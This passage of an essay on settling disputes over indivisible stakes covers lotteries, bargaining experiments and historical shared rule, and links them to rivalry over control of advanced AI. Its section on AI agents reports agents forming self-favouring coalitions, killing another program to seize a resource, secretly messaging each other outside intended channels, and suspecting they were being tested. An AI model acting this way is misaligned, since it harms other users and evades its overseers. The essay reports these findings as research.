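A loser may be more willing to obey the result of a draw if it thinks the draw was fair. Elster defends lots for cases where there are no good reasons to prefer one side, or where finding such reasons would not be worth it. One of his examples, a custody dispute, closely resembles a war over an indivisible stake. Only one parent can have sole custody, and a long court battle harms the child. Elster thinks in most cases nobody can tell which parent would be better for the child, so a coin toss would do no worse than a court and would spare the child the battle. One critic called the idea callous and an evasion of responsibility.

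The philosopher John Broome is less enthusiastic about lots. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, for Broome, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, the perfectly fair solution is to give it to neither. A lottery gives them an equal chance but only one of them gets the prize, so it is second best, and right only if the good it does outweighs the unfairness.

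Piller suggests that two competing states might rather see a prestigious project go to neither of them than draw lots for it at even odds. In the running example, leaving the prize unused would be even less stable than a draw, because both sides would have nothing and could gain by attacking. Leaving it unused might work for rivals who mainly want to keep the prize from each other.

For unequal claims, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, which gives the stronger claim a better chance but still gives the weaker one some chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if a medicine could save either one person's life or another person's little finger, giving the finger even a one-in-a-thousand chance seems wrong. Piller finds weighted lotteries fair when the claims are nearly equal, but is uneasy about them when one claim is much stronger. Elster opposes them because a needy person who lost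 to someone with much less need would find the result monstrously unjust. This matters for peace as well as fairness, since a loser who feels that way is unlikely to abide by the result.

The weights are also hard to calculate. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood consider this a decisive objection to Broome's theory. Sharadin replies that the difficulty doesn't affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. Even if Sharadin is right, rivals still have to agree on the weights before they can hold a draw.

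The odds that prevent a war may be unfair, because a stronger army doesn't give its owner a stronger claim. If A and B have equal claims and A's chance of winning a war is 0.6, an even draw is fair and acceptable to both. If A's chance is 0.8, it will insist on at least 0.64, and B must choose between an unfair draw and a war that is worth even less to it. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, prefers lotteries to auctions because lotteries exclude unjust influences, but weighting the draw by military strength lets one of those influences back in.

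### Why do states so rarely draw lots?

People often dislike drawing lots even when the loser will certainly have to comply. Saunders notes the public outcry in Brighton and Hove, in England, when lotteries decided who got school places. The economist Robert Aumann, quoted in *Why Be Random?* (2019), found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin".

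Elster's explanation is that people want reasons for what they do, and will keep looking for them even when they could end up worse off. In an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, subjects could choose one of two apartments or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. More of them kept looking when the two apartments were good in different ways than when both were fairly poor but one was clearly better. Leaders also have to think about blame. A commander who picks a plan of attack at random to confuse the enemy may be doing the right thing, but will face harsh criticism if the attack fails. Losing a province on a coin toss would probably be even harder for a leader to explain.

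Even people who agree to a draw may change their minds. Elster notes that equal chances may seem acceptable while the "coin is hovering in the air", but once it lands, the loser may complain that they never had a fair hearing.

Timing also seems to matter. In seventeenth-century England, local gentry sometimes persuaded rival candidates for Parliament to draw lots, because losing by chance was less dishonourable than being rejected by the community. This could work while the candidates saw the contest as an embarrassment, but once they had exchanged too many insults, neither would settle for anything but victory. One candidate refused to draw lots because people might think rumours had turned the voters against him.

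Drawing lots has been more common where people took the result to be God's will. Elster repeats a story about a Nestorian abbot who cast lots to find out whether his heretical monks or the orthodox bishops held the truth. The bishops won, and the abbot and most of his monks went over to them. They thought they had learned who was right, which gave them a reason to obey that the loser of a coin toss doesn't have.

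The lack of an enforcer may be enough to explain why states so rarely draw lots for large stakes. Elster finds that lots have been used most widely to fill public offices and to share out burdens such as military service, where an authority can usually make people accept the result. But enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because deciding child custody by coin toss remains only a proposal, even though courts could enforce the result. States might refuse to leave large stakes to chance even if they found a way to bind themselves. AI systems might not share this dislike of chance, but those negotiating for human leaders would still have to persuade the leaders to accept the draw.

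## What do people and AI agents do with a single prize in experiments?

Students in laboratory experiments agree to toss a coin for a prize far more often than states do, and many of them accept the result even when they are free to keep fighting. AI agents that share one computer have invented rules for taking turns on it. In nearly all of these experiments, the prize is small and a new one is available within minutes, so the results are better evidence about recurring disputes than about a stake that someone wins permanently.

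### Tossing a coin instead of fighting

Economists often model a fight as a contest in which each player spends money to raise its chance of winning, as people do when they buy raffle tickets, and neither player gets the money back. In *Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) had 180 students at an American university compete in this way for a prize of 100 "francs", worth $4. Each student played 30 rounds, changing partner and role after the first 15. In half of the sessions, the two players could first agree to toss a fair coin for the prize, and the computer enforced the result.

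One player in each pair was stronger, with each franc it spent on the fight counting one and a half times as much as its partner's in balanced pairs and four times as much in unbalanced pairs. If both players spend what game theory predicts, the stronger one wins 60 per cent of fights in a balanced pair and can expect 36 francs after paying for the fight. In an unbalanced pair it wins 80 per cent and can expect 64 francs. The coin toss is worth 50 francs to each player, so the weaker player should always accept it, while the stronger player should accept it in a balanced pair and refuse it in an unbalanced one.

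Pairs of equal strength used the coin in 63 per cent of rounds, compared with 40 per cent for unequal pairs. Equal strength made peace more likely, as the model predicted, but the predicted rates were 100 per cent for equal pairs and zero for unequal ones.

Without the coin toss, students in unbalanced pairs spent about 45 francs a round on fighting instead of the predicted 32, so they had less reason to fight than the model assumed. If the stronger player paid half of the 45 francs, a fight was worth about 57 francs to that player, only 7 more than the coin toss. Stronger players in these pairs also chose to fight more often as the rounds went on. It is harder to explain why balanced pairs still fought in more than a third of rounds when they could toss a coin, since fighting cost them about 55 francs a round without one. The player who refused the toss was usually the stronger one.

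A weighted coin might have prevented more fights. In an unbalanced pair, both players would have been better off using any coin that gave the stronger player a 64 to 96 per cent chance of winning than fighting. Kimbrough and colleagues offered only an even coin, and suggest that future experiments let players bargain over the odds.

### When the loser can refuse the result

The loser in that experiment had to accept the toss, but in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) let the loser go back on it. In their experiment, 198 students competed in evenly matched pairs for a prize of 100 francs (this time worth $1) in each of 30 rounds. After the toss, either player could reject the result and start a fight worth 25 francs to each of them. A loser who cared only about the money from that round would always fight.

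Some pairs saw a coin toss automatically, some could choose whether to have one, and some had to pay 5 francs each for it.

| How the toss came about | Rounds in which the pair saw a toss | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers kept to the result of the toss, although nobody made them. Those who had paid for it were the most reliable, which Kimbrough and colleagues think is because paying signals a willingness to cooperate. They recommend that people who design ways to settle conflicts get the parties to invest in the process. But the fee put most pairs off, and those pairs fought more than the others. The 78 per cent covers only pairs who were willing to pay, so the fee may have selected trustworthy players rather than made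 anyone more trustworthy.

A few pairs turned the fight itself into a cheap lottery. Some of the 46 pairs who faced the fee never tossed a coin in the rounds the researchers analysed. Five of these pairs "fought" every time but spent so little that they kept, on average, more than 90 of the 100 francs between them. When each side spends 2 francs, a fight is an even draw with a small entry charge. This is a little like the old custom, which the paper mentions, of settling a battle by single combat.

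Each pair stayed together for all 30 rounds, which gave losers a reason to accept the toss. If both players always accepted it, each could expect 50 francs per future round, compared with 25 if they always fought. The experiment is therefore closer to a series of small draws than to one large draw. The final round is the closest comparison for rivals who will contest a stake only once, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because players behaved differently near the end. Other cut-offs did not change their conclusions, though a single round out of 30 could hardly change an average.

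### Paying the other side to give way

In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) paired 104 students with a new partner in every round. The two players were equally strong and competed for a prize of 60 points, worth $2. In some sessions, one player could offer the other a payment to stay out of the fight, and an accepted offer was binding. In theory, each player could expect to gain 15 points from a fight, so an offer of 15 should have been enough to prevent one.

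The average offer was 26 points, close to an even split, but responders rejected about a third of offers. They accepted 17 per cent of offers below 20 points, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and every offer above 40. The average rejected offer was 23 points, while a fight was worth only 3.5 points on average because both players spent so heavily. In sessions without side payments, pairs kept just 1.4 of the 60 points after subtracting what they spent on fighting.

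Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some students enjoyed winning. In earlier experiments by Sheremeta, people spent money in contests for a prize worth nothing. Other students may have resented that their partner got to make the offer only by luck. Students who made low offers when proposing also tended to reject offers when responding, so part of the pattern seems to come from individual taste. Some students may have valued the fight itself enough to turn down real money, which narrows the bargaining range.

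In other sessions, the responder could take the payment and fight anyway. Players made offers in more than two-thirds of rounds, although theory predicts that they would make none. Responders accepted 327 payments, yet only about 75 of the 540 rounds (14 per cent) ended without a fight, compared with 68 per cent when agreements were binding. Still, players who fought after an offer spent less on fighting.

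Unenforced agreements therefore did much worse in this experiment than among the coin-tossers, probably because these players met a stranger in each round and had no relationship to protect. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, rivals over a permanent stake would behave more like the strangers than the long-term partners, because the loser can't expect the winner to return the favour later.

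### Winning a prize that brings power

Students who lost one round of these games were just as strong in the next, but the loser of a dispute over strategic territory or control of AI might never recover. That risk creates a commitment problem.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of commitment problems and private information. Commitment problems sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was shifting between the players, private information made no significant further difference. This fits Powell's emphasis on commitment. But the comparison covers only situations where a shift in power already gave the players a reason to fight, so it doesn't show that private information is harmless in other situations. Quek also compared the results with Japan's decision-making before the Pacific War, to see whether the same mechanism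 operated outside the laboratory.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied preventive wars, in which a declining side attacks before its rival becomes stronger. These wars almost disappeared when fighting was costly and the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. If the two sides are disputing only a single prize, the rising side would need something else to offer.

Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A loser with everything at stake would be more tempted to fight, but both sides would also have more reason to fear a fight that destroyed most of the prize. The coin-toss and side-payment experiments can't settle which effect would be greater, because the games were worth only a few dollars. Students took home between about $22 and $25 on average, including $20 for turning up.

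### When money makes things worse

Both the prizes and the side payments in these games were money, so a payment could make up for losing. This may not work for something that people regard as sacred. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Israelis and Palestinians on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Offering material incentives for a compromise increased violent opposition to it, but opposition fell if the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

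In the bargaining model, adding money to a deal can make it more attractive but never less. The result from Ginges and colleagues suggests that, for some people, the offer of money changes what the deal means. They may see giving up sacred land for peace as a painful sacrifice, but giving it up for cash as a sale. A symbolic concession avoids this problem because the other side also gives up something sacred. However, the experiments cover only one conflict, and opposing a proposed compromise is different from walking out of negotiations when war is the alternative.

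Later work from the same line of research studied a wider range of people. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod report random surveys of three publics, which they contrast with the common practice of studying American college students who volunteer. They also interviewed leaders, to compare their answers with those of the people they led. They conclude that sacred values make disputes much harder to resolve, but that reframing those values can help to overcome the obstacles. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review, warns that buying off committed fighters with material incentives could backfire, and that businesslike negotiation would probably fail in the most intractable conflicts. Because the research overlaps, these papers do not independently confirm the 2007 result.

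A survey of the wider public found more room for agreement. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, prisoner releases, unrestricted access to holy sites for all, and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. People on both sides generally valued such deals more than ones that created an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains.

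These findings are compatible with those on sacred values. Recognition is a symbolic concession, and sharing access to a holy site leaves aside the harder question of who owns it. Prisoner releases and freedom of movement are practical benefits, but unlike cash, they do not amount to buying something sacred. The survey measured the average views of each public, and a deal that most people prefer can still fail if a committed minority is ready to use violence against it. The researchers also found that exposure to violence reduced the prospects for agreement.

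### Coding agents sharing one computer

Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, gave five AI agents separate programming tasks but one shared computer for running and testing their work, which only one agent could use at a time. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, usually within 25 minutes. Before each set of turns, the agents requested a place in the queue and a length of time, and bid from a budget of 1,000 credits. They could also send one another private messages. They then voted on the order.

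The researchers built bidding into the system and told the agents to decide mainly by bids. The agents added other rules without being told to. They often let the shortest job go first, as in 44 per cent of rounds with Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. They also gave priority to whoever had the nearest deadline or had arrived first.

One agent proposed breaking ties by letting the lowest task number go first, because every agent could apply this rule without coordinating. Another agent later cited the rule as established practice. The rule ignores who deserves the place, as a coin toss would, and doesn't need a coin that everybody trusts. However, it favours the same agent in every tie until the tasks change. Kumar and colleagues list 21 types of behaviour, none of which is a random draw, though they don't claim that the list is complete.

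Some agents also gave up a good place in return for a later favour, and kept such promises even when they would have gained by breaking them. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". This kind of reciprocity appeared in 19 per cent of rounds with Opus 5 and 18 per cent with the Chinese model GLM-5.3, but hardly ever with older or smaller models. When the researchers stopped GLM-5.3 from remembering earlier rounds, its reciprocity fell to zero. Even with memory, some agreements broke down into bidding wars late in the run. Expecting to meet again seems to have given the agents, like the students, a reason to keep their promises.

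The agents' rules were not always fair. In between 2 and 6 per cent of rounds with three of the eight models, some agents formed coalitions that favoured their members over others with similar needs. A larger budget could also help an agent get ahead, but with GLM-5.3 this advantage shrank as the agent's credits ran down. The richer agent won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its credits left, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. A decisive strategic advantage might instead grow, because the holder could use it to gain still more power.

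With GLM-5.3, agents that were running out of time bid more than twice as much as the others during the first two tasks. In the third they bid only 70 credits on average, against 225 for agents with more time, and in the fourth the two groups bid about the same. Kumar and colleagues think that the agents had learned to step aside when they could no longer finish. An agent loses little by stepping aside if it will soon get another task, but a party facing permanent defeat has no such reason to give way.

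Computer time is also much easier to share than a throne. Only one agent can go first, but the next may have its turn within minutes, and no agent in the experiment could seize the computer by force. The paper does cite a case of force elsewhere, in which agents killed another program to free up a resource. It also describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact left each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They invented signals, including HOLD and VETO, for handling shared files. Nobody had set this up as a test of cooperation, so it is evidence that such rules can arise outside experiments.

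Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' rules helped them finish more work. AI judges classified the behaviour, mostly from what the agents wrote. At least one agent reasoned that it was in a negotiation exercise and that graders were probably checking its answers. An agent may keep its promises only because it suspects a test. A competition for computer time is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real chance to take control.

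### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Other AI agents have been much less reliable. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2025 play a board game against copies of themselves. Two players crossed a grid of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. A player earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it had left.

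The players could promise to pay for some of each other's steps, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average, they failed to make 32 per cent of the payments that came due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the small model Qwen-3-30B. Some players may have failed to pay because they had run out of chips, not because they chose to break a promise.

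In other games, the agents first negotiated a contract. One version turned the agreement into a structured record, and the game's software made the payments automatically. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with this contract, compared with 61 per cent without one. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and an AI judge interpreted it at every move, the figure was 46 per cent. The agents seem to have relied too heavily on these contracts and turned down further trades they still needed.

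Contracts worked differently when one player could reach the goal alone. The structured version raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Stronger players often agreed to equal terms although they could have asked for more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot better deals, so more capable agents might negotiate better terms for themselves. A third version, where players could promise each other points for reaching the goal, already showed some sign of this. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average in the contracts they negotiated.

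The game tests commitment more than indivisibility, because both players can reach the goal and neither has to lose. Most models played each board only once with each type of contract and had no later games in which to build a reputation, so enforcement had to come from the software. It set a player's score to zero if the player couldn't make a payment required by the structured contract. The software could do this because neither player controlled it. If the prize were control over everything, including whatever enforced the contract, the winner could cancel the penalty.

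## How have rivals shared territory and offices they called indivisible?

Rivals have sometimes shared a country, a church or a prime minister's office that each wanted whole. They have ruled it together, taken turns, divided its use without settling who owned it, or put off the question of ownership. A few of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. But in most cases, either someone stronger than the rivals backed the deal or neither side had much to gain by breaking it.

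### Joint sovereignty

Andorra, a small country in the Pyrenees, has had two rulers at once since 1278. The bishop of Urgell and the count of Foix both claimed its valleys, and the bishopric and the count's family had been in conflict for nearly a century. According to the Consell General's *Els senyors d'Andorra, els coprínceps*, a short history from Andorra's parliament, the king of Aragon, who wanted no more rebellions in his kingdom, initiated their settlement. In a lecture reported in alto.ad's *Historian* (2025), the historian Albert Villaró describes the settlement as an arbitration ruling, not a treaty, and names six mediators who shaped it.

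The two lords, a bishop and a count, shared Andorra without dividing the land. The Andorrans paid tribute to the bishop one year and to the count the next. Each lord had his own bailiff, and the bailiffs judged cases together, though either could act alone if the other was away. Both lords could call up Andorran men to fight, but not against each other. In 1288 they also agreed that neither would build a fortress in Andorra, which made it harder for either to seize the whole territory.

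Gascón i Chopo (2019), in *Cosenyoriu asimètric*, points out that the shares were unequal. The bishop could collect at most 4,000 sous in the years when the tribute was his, while the count's tribute had no limit, and the count also took more of the court revenues. In return, each new count had to do homage to the bishop as his vassal. Exchanging money for honour in this way may have been easier to agree on than an equal split of both.

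The king of Aragon ranked above both lords and could punish them. When one king died in 1396, Count Mateu of Foix claimed the crown for his wife, the dead king's daughter, and invaded Catalonia through Andorra. The new king drove Mateu out and confiscated the valleys. He agreed to start returning the family's lands in 1400, after Mateu's death, but demanded guarantees first.

Villaró thinks that the arrangement survived because the two lords were roughly equal in power, and that a much stronger lord would have absorbed Andorra. This explains the early period better than the later one. As Gascón i Chopo shows, the counts' heirs became far more powerful than the bishops, gaining the throne of Navarre in 1479 and of France in 1589. By then the balance between France and Spain probably mattered more. *Moments perillosos pel manteniment de la jurisdicció d'Andorra*, a study of the threats to Andorra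 from the fourteenth century to the eighteenth, credits respect for the joint lordship with keeping Andorra from becoming part of Aragon, France or Spain. But this doesn't explain why such powerful neighbours respected it.

Today's co-princes, the bishop and the president of France, have far less to fight over than the medieval lords did. The 1993 constitution, available in English as the University of Minnesota's *Constitution of Andorra*, places sovereignty in the Andorran people and makes the princes "jointly and indivisibly" the head of state. If one prince can't sign a law in time, the other's signature is enough.

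Britain and France shared the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu, by running two governments side by side. Settlers from both countries lived there, and neither country wanted the other to annex the islands. Under the joint rule that began in 1906, each government had its own police and laws, and there was also a joint court. British subjects answered to British officials and French citizens to French ones, while the islanders were citizens of neither country. Lawyers call joint sovereignty a condominium, and critics nicknamed this one the "pandemonium". When the islands got an elected assembly in the 1970s, the British and French commissioners could each veto its decisions.

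Britain and France shared the islands until independence in 1980, when neither rival got them. No outside power enforced the deal. The two countries were allies for most of the period, and they stood to lose more from a quarrel over the islands than the islands were worth.

### The Brčko District

The stake was much larger in Brčko, a town in northern Bosnia. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement kept Bosnia and Herzegovina as one state with two self-governing "entities", the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the Serb-led Republika Srpska. The negotiators couldn't agree which entity should have Brčko. They left most of the area with Republika Srpska for the time being, and all sides promised to accept an international tribunal's decision.

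The Office of the High Representative, which oversees the peace agreement, published the decision as *Arbitral Tribunal for Dispute over Inter-Entity Boundary in Brcko Area, Final Award* (1999). Republika Srpska had argued that the town was a vital link between its two halves. The Federation had replied that the area was historically Bosniak and Croat, that it was central Bosnia's gateway to Europe, and that Serb forces had captured the town and driven out the Bosniaks and Croats.

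The tribunal made the whole Brčko district part of both entities' territory but let neither govern it. A separate multi-ethnic government runs the district under the Bosnian state. Counting the land for both entities addressed two of Republika Srpska's demands by keeping its territory connected on the map and increasing its share of Bosnia's land. Neither entity could base troops in the district, much as neither lord could build a fortress in Andorra.

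If one entity seriously broke the rules, the tribunal could give the whole district to the other. Suppose that sharing Brčko was worth half as much to an entity as having it alone, and that a violation would end in either sole control or losing everything. An entity would then gain by breaking the rules only if it had a better than even chance of ending up with sole control. But each entity would gain if the tribunal found the other guilty, so each had a reason to provoke or exaggerate the other's violations. The tribunal's threat also depended on foreign troops who could carry it out.

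Temporary possession is dangerous because it can become harder to reverse each year, as it did in Brčko before the ruling. About 26,000 displaced Serbs had moved into the town, most of them into homes that belonged to Bosniaks and Croats. The tribunal found that hard-line local officials had urged them to stay in order to keep the town in Serb hands. It suggested an ethnic formula for seats in the new district's assembly, so that no group could gain sole control by moving more of its people in.

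An international supervisor oversaw Brčko from 1997. In August 2012 the supervisor stopped intervening but kept all the powers of the post, as the Office of the High Representative announced in *Brčko Supervisor Roderick Moore Suspends Functions* (2012). The post still exists, and Louis Crishock, the acting High Representative, held it in October 2026, according to Sarajevo Times' *Acting High Representative Crishock visits Brcko District's Election Commission* (2026).

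People in Bosnia disagree about whether the settlement is holding. At a meeting in Sarajevo covered in Federalna's *Krug 99* (2026), speakers warned that violations were drawing the district back towards the entities. One of them, Enes Pašalić, objected to residents holding citizenship of an entity, although the tribunal had proposed in 1999 letting them choose one. In Federalna's *Milić* (2026), Brčko's mayor, Siniša Milić, rejected the accusations the next day and blamed them on people who had lost influence.

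A bigger threat comes from outside the district. The Crisis Group noted in late 2011 that the supervisor dealt only with Brčko's internal government and couldn't affect security in Bosnia as a whole. In an October 2026 report, the High Representative warned that obstruction by Republika Srpska was helping to split the country in practice, though direct challenges to the constitution had eased since early 2025 (summarised in Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u*, 2026). The tribunal had reasoned that Republika Srpska had no military need for the corridor as long as Bosnia stayed united and peaceful. If Republika Srpska seceded, it would need the corridor again.

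### Taking turns

France and Spain take turns governing Pheasant Island, an uninhabited river island on their border that covers less than a hectare. Their negotiators made peace there in 1659. An 1856 treaty made the island joint property, and under a 1901 agreement Spain runs it from February to July and France from August to January. Neither country needs an enforcer, because the island has almost no practical value and each gets it back within six months.

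Central Vienna was a much more valuable place to share. After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France divided Austria into zones and most of its capital into sectors. None of them would leave the historic centre, with its government buildings, to a rival. They ran it together, and a different power took charge each month. The arrangement lasted through some of the tensest years of the Cold War, until the occupation ended in 1955.

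The power in charge of Vienna each month could not expel the other three, because their troops remained in the city. The occupiers also recognised a single Austrian government, and from 1946 most of its laws took effect unless all four objected, so no single power could block them. Rotation alone can't explain the peace, because Berlin's four-power command also had a rotating chair, yet the Soviet Union walked out in 1948 and blockaded the western sectors.

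Israel has rotated the office of prime minister between rivals. In the 1984 election, the left-wing Alignment won 44 of the 120 seats and the right-wing Likud won 41, and neither could form a government without the other. They agreed that Shimon Peres of the Alignment would be prime minister first and hand over to Likud's Yitzhak Shamir about halfway through the term. Peres did so in October 1986, and Shamir served out the term. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but the two blocs still needed each other and had equal numbers in the inner cabinet.

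In 2020, Likud's Benjamin Netanyahu and his rival Benny Gantz made a similar deal, this time backed by a change to Israel's basic laws. Netanyahu would be prime minister first and hand over to Gantz in November 2021. If Netanyahu brought down the government early, Gantz was to become prime minister until the election, unless the government fell because it had not passed a budget. The two leaders quarrelled over the budget, the deadline passed in December 2020, and parliament dissolved automatically. Netanyahu stayed in office until the following June, and Gantz never became prime minister.

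This rotation failed even though it had stronger legal backing than Shamir's. Critics accused Netanyahu of blocking the budget to avoid the handover, while Netanyahu blamed Gantz's party. Whoever was right, the prime minister could end the rotation by not acting on the budget. Gantz was also in a weaker position than Shamir had been, because his alliance had split when he joined the government.

Rotation works only if the holder cannot use its turn to end the rotation. In the earlier example, where A held the prize for three years and B for two, A would hand over when its term ended because waiting was worth more to it than war. But if A has used its term to raise its chance of winning a war above 0.71, it does better to fight. A smaller gain is enough for B, which would rather fight than hand over once its own chance rises from 0.4 to above 0.46.

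Shorter terms help because they give the holder less time to build an advantage. The rivals also have to keep some powers away from whoever holds the office, above all control of the armed forces and of the date of the handover. Taking turns is easier with an office than with a capability. A prime minister who steps down no longer commands the ministries, but an actor that had sole control of the most advanced AI systems for a year could afterward keep copies or use what it had learned.

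### Dividing the use and leaving the title open

The churches that share the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem have never fully agreed on who owns which parts of it. An Ottoman decree of 1852 froze each community's rights and duties as they stood, an arrangement known as the Status Quo. Cleaning or repairing a part of the building can count as evidence of possession, so even sweeping can start a fight. A wooden ladder has stood on a ledge above the entrance since at least the nineteenth century because no community may move it without the others' consent.

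Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli authorities have each upheld these rules in turn. The main drawback is delay. An earthquake in 1927 damaged the shrine around the tomb, and British officials propped it up with iron girders in 1947. The churches agreed to restore it only in 2016, a year after Israeli police had briefly closed it as unsafe. Until then, they had found the decay easier to accept than a repair that might strengthen a rival's claim.

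A looser arrangement applies to the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif. After capturing it in 1967, Israel left daily administration to an Islamic trust with ties to Jordan but kept control of security. Muslims could pray there, while everyone else could only visit. Israel claims sovereignty over the site, which Jordan and the Palestinians reject. Unlike the authorities at the Holy Sepulchre, Israel both polices the site and is a party to the dispute. In recent years its police have increasingly tolerated Jewish prayer there. The stronger side can change a division of use gradually without announcing that it has ended the arrangement.

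### Postponing the claims

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959 and took effect in 1961, did not settle these claims. No state gave up its claim or recognised anyone else's by signing. While the treaty is in force, no country can make a new claim or extend an old one, and nothing a country does there can strengthen its legal position.

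This last rule removes much of the incentive for claimants to build bases and send settlers before their rivals do. The treaty also bans military activity other than support for science, and the main members can inspect one another's stations at any time. No outside authority enforces the treaty. Argentina and Britain both stayed in it through their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area.

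In 1959, claimants lost little by waiting, since nobody could make much money from Antarctica. The signatories later banned mining as well, in a protocol that took effect in 1998. From 2048, any of the main members can ask for a conference to review it. If mining became profitable, a claimant might no longer be content to wait. Postponement therefore suits stakes that will not suddenly become valuable and that no party can secure while the others wait.

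### Owning land in another country

Ecuador and Peru fought a short war in 1995 over an unmarked stretch of their jungle border. Ecuadorian soldiers defended a post called Tiwinza, which became a symbol of national pride that any Ecuadorian president would find hard to give up. Peru said the post was on its side of the border. In 1998, the congresses of both countries agreed to accept whatever Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States decided, as guarantors of a 1942 border treaty. The four guarantors then worked out a settlement that year.

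The guarantors put the border where Peru wanted it, but Peru gave Ecuador one square kilometre at Tiwinza as private property. Peruvian law still applies there, and Ecuador can't station soldiers or police on the land. Ecuador also gained trading and navigation rights on the Amazon. The settlement has lasted 28 years.

Sosis's argument about sacred land seems to fit this case well, although the land was sacred only in a national sense. Ecuador could say it had kept Tiwinza, and Peru could say it had given up no territory. The solution worked because ownership mattered most to one side and sovereignty to the other. It would not have helped if both had insisted on sovereignty.

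### A division that failed

In Ayodhya, in northern India, a sixteenth-century mosque stood on ground that many Hindus believe is the birthplace of the god Ram. After clashes in the 1850s, British officials put up a railing. Muslims prayed inside the mosque, and Hindus worshipped in the outer courtyard. This arrangement lasted about ninety years. In 1949 a group of Hindus placed idols inside the mosque, and officials locked it. A Hindu crowd tore the mosque down in 1992, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

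In 2010 a regional high court ordered a three-way partition of the 2.77-acre (1.1-hectare) site. It assigned one third each to a Muslim board, a Hindu religious order, and the infant Ram, whom Indian law treats as a legal person with human representatives. None of them had asked for a partition, and all sides appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the order in 2011. In 2019 it awarded the whole site to the Hindu side for a temple and ordered the government to give the Muslim board five acres elsewhere. The temple opened in January 2024, but by 2025 work on the new mosque had not begun.

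The land was easy to divide, and Hindus and Muslims had once shared it. But Goddard and Hassner both describe how such disputes harden over time, and by 2010 a third of the site mattered little to parties who had spent decades demanding all of it. An appeal also did far less harm than a war and destroyed almost none of the site's value, so a party that could gamble on winning the whole site in court had little reason to accept a third.

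The five acres were a side payment, but not one the Muslim side had negotiated in return for giving way. The board accepted the land, while other Muslim groups asked the court to reconsider and lost. The calm that followed came more from the state's power and the losing side's lack of a better option than from the fairness of the compensation.

### Why some arrangements last

| Stake | Arrangement | How long it lasted | What mainly held the parties to it |
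|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra | Joint rule | Since 1278 | The king of Aragon, later probably the balance between France and Spain |
| New Hebrides | Two parallel governments | 1906–1980 | Wider relations between Britain and France |
| Brčko | Territory of both entities, which neither governs | Since 1999 | Foreign troops, a supervisor and the threat of losing everything |
| Pheasant Island | Six-month turns | Since 1901 | Almost nothing to gain by breaking it |
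| Central Vienna | One-month turns | 1945–1955 | The troops of four powers |
| Israel's prime ministership, 1984 | Two turns of about two years | Full term | Neither bloc could govern alone |
| Israel's prime ministership, 2020 | Two turns of 18 months | Failed before the handover | A law and an agreement with a gap |
| Holy Sepulchre | Fixed areas, hours and duties | Since 1852 | Successive governments |
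| Antarctica | Frozen claims | Since 1961 | Inspections and the low value of the land |
| Tiwinza | Ownership without sovereignty | Since 1998 | Four guarantor states and wider gains from peace |
| Ayodhya | Three-way partition | Never took effect | Nothing, since all sides appealed |

Arrangements for sharing something valuable nearly always had a strong outside enforcer or a balance of power between the parties. Brčko and the Holy Sepulchre had enforcers, central Vienna and the Israeli rotation of 1984 had a balance, and medieval Andorra seems to have had both. The arrangements that needed neither covered a tiny island and Antarctica. Rivals over something as valuable as control of advanced AI would presumably need an enforcer or a balance too, and AI-run enforcement is one possible substitute for a stronger state.

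A balance of power protects a settlement only while the balance lasts. Peres and Shamir's blocs stayed evenly matched for the few years their rotation required, but Gantz's position weakened before his turn as prime minister came. In Ayodhya, the Hindu side had the larger population and, by 2019, a national government that had promised the temple. It could expect to do better by waiting than by accepting a third of the site.

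A reversible settlement is easier to sign because nobody has to give up hope for good. The states that claim parts of Antarctica could agree to wait because each kept its claim. But the same hope can prolong a dispute, which is why the churches in Jerusalem still guard their rights over a broom or a ladder. Peru and Ecuador avoided this problem at Tiwinza by making the division permanent. A party can also do something irreversible during the truce, as the crowd did when it demolished the mosque in Ayodhya.

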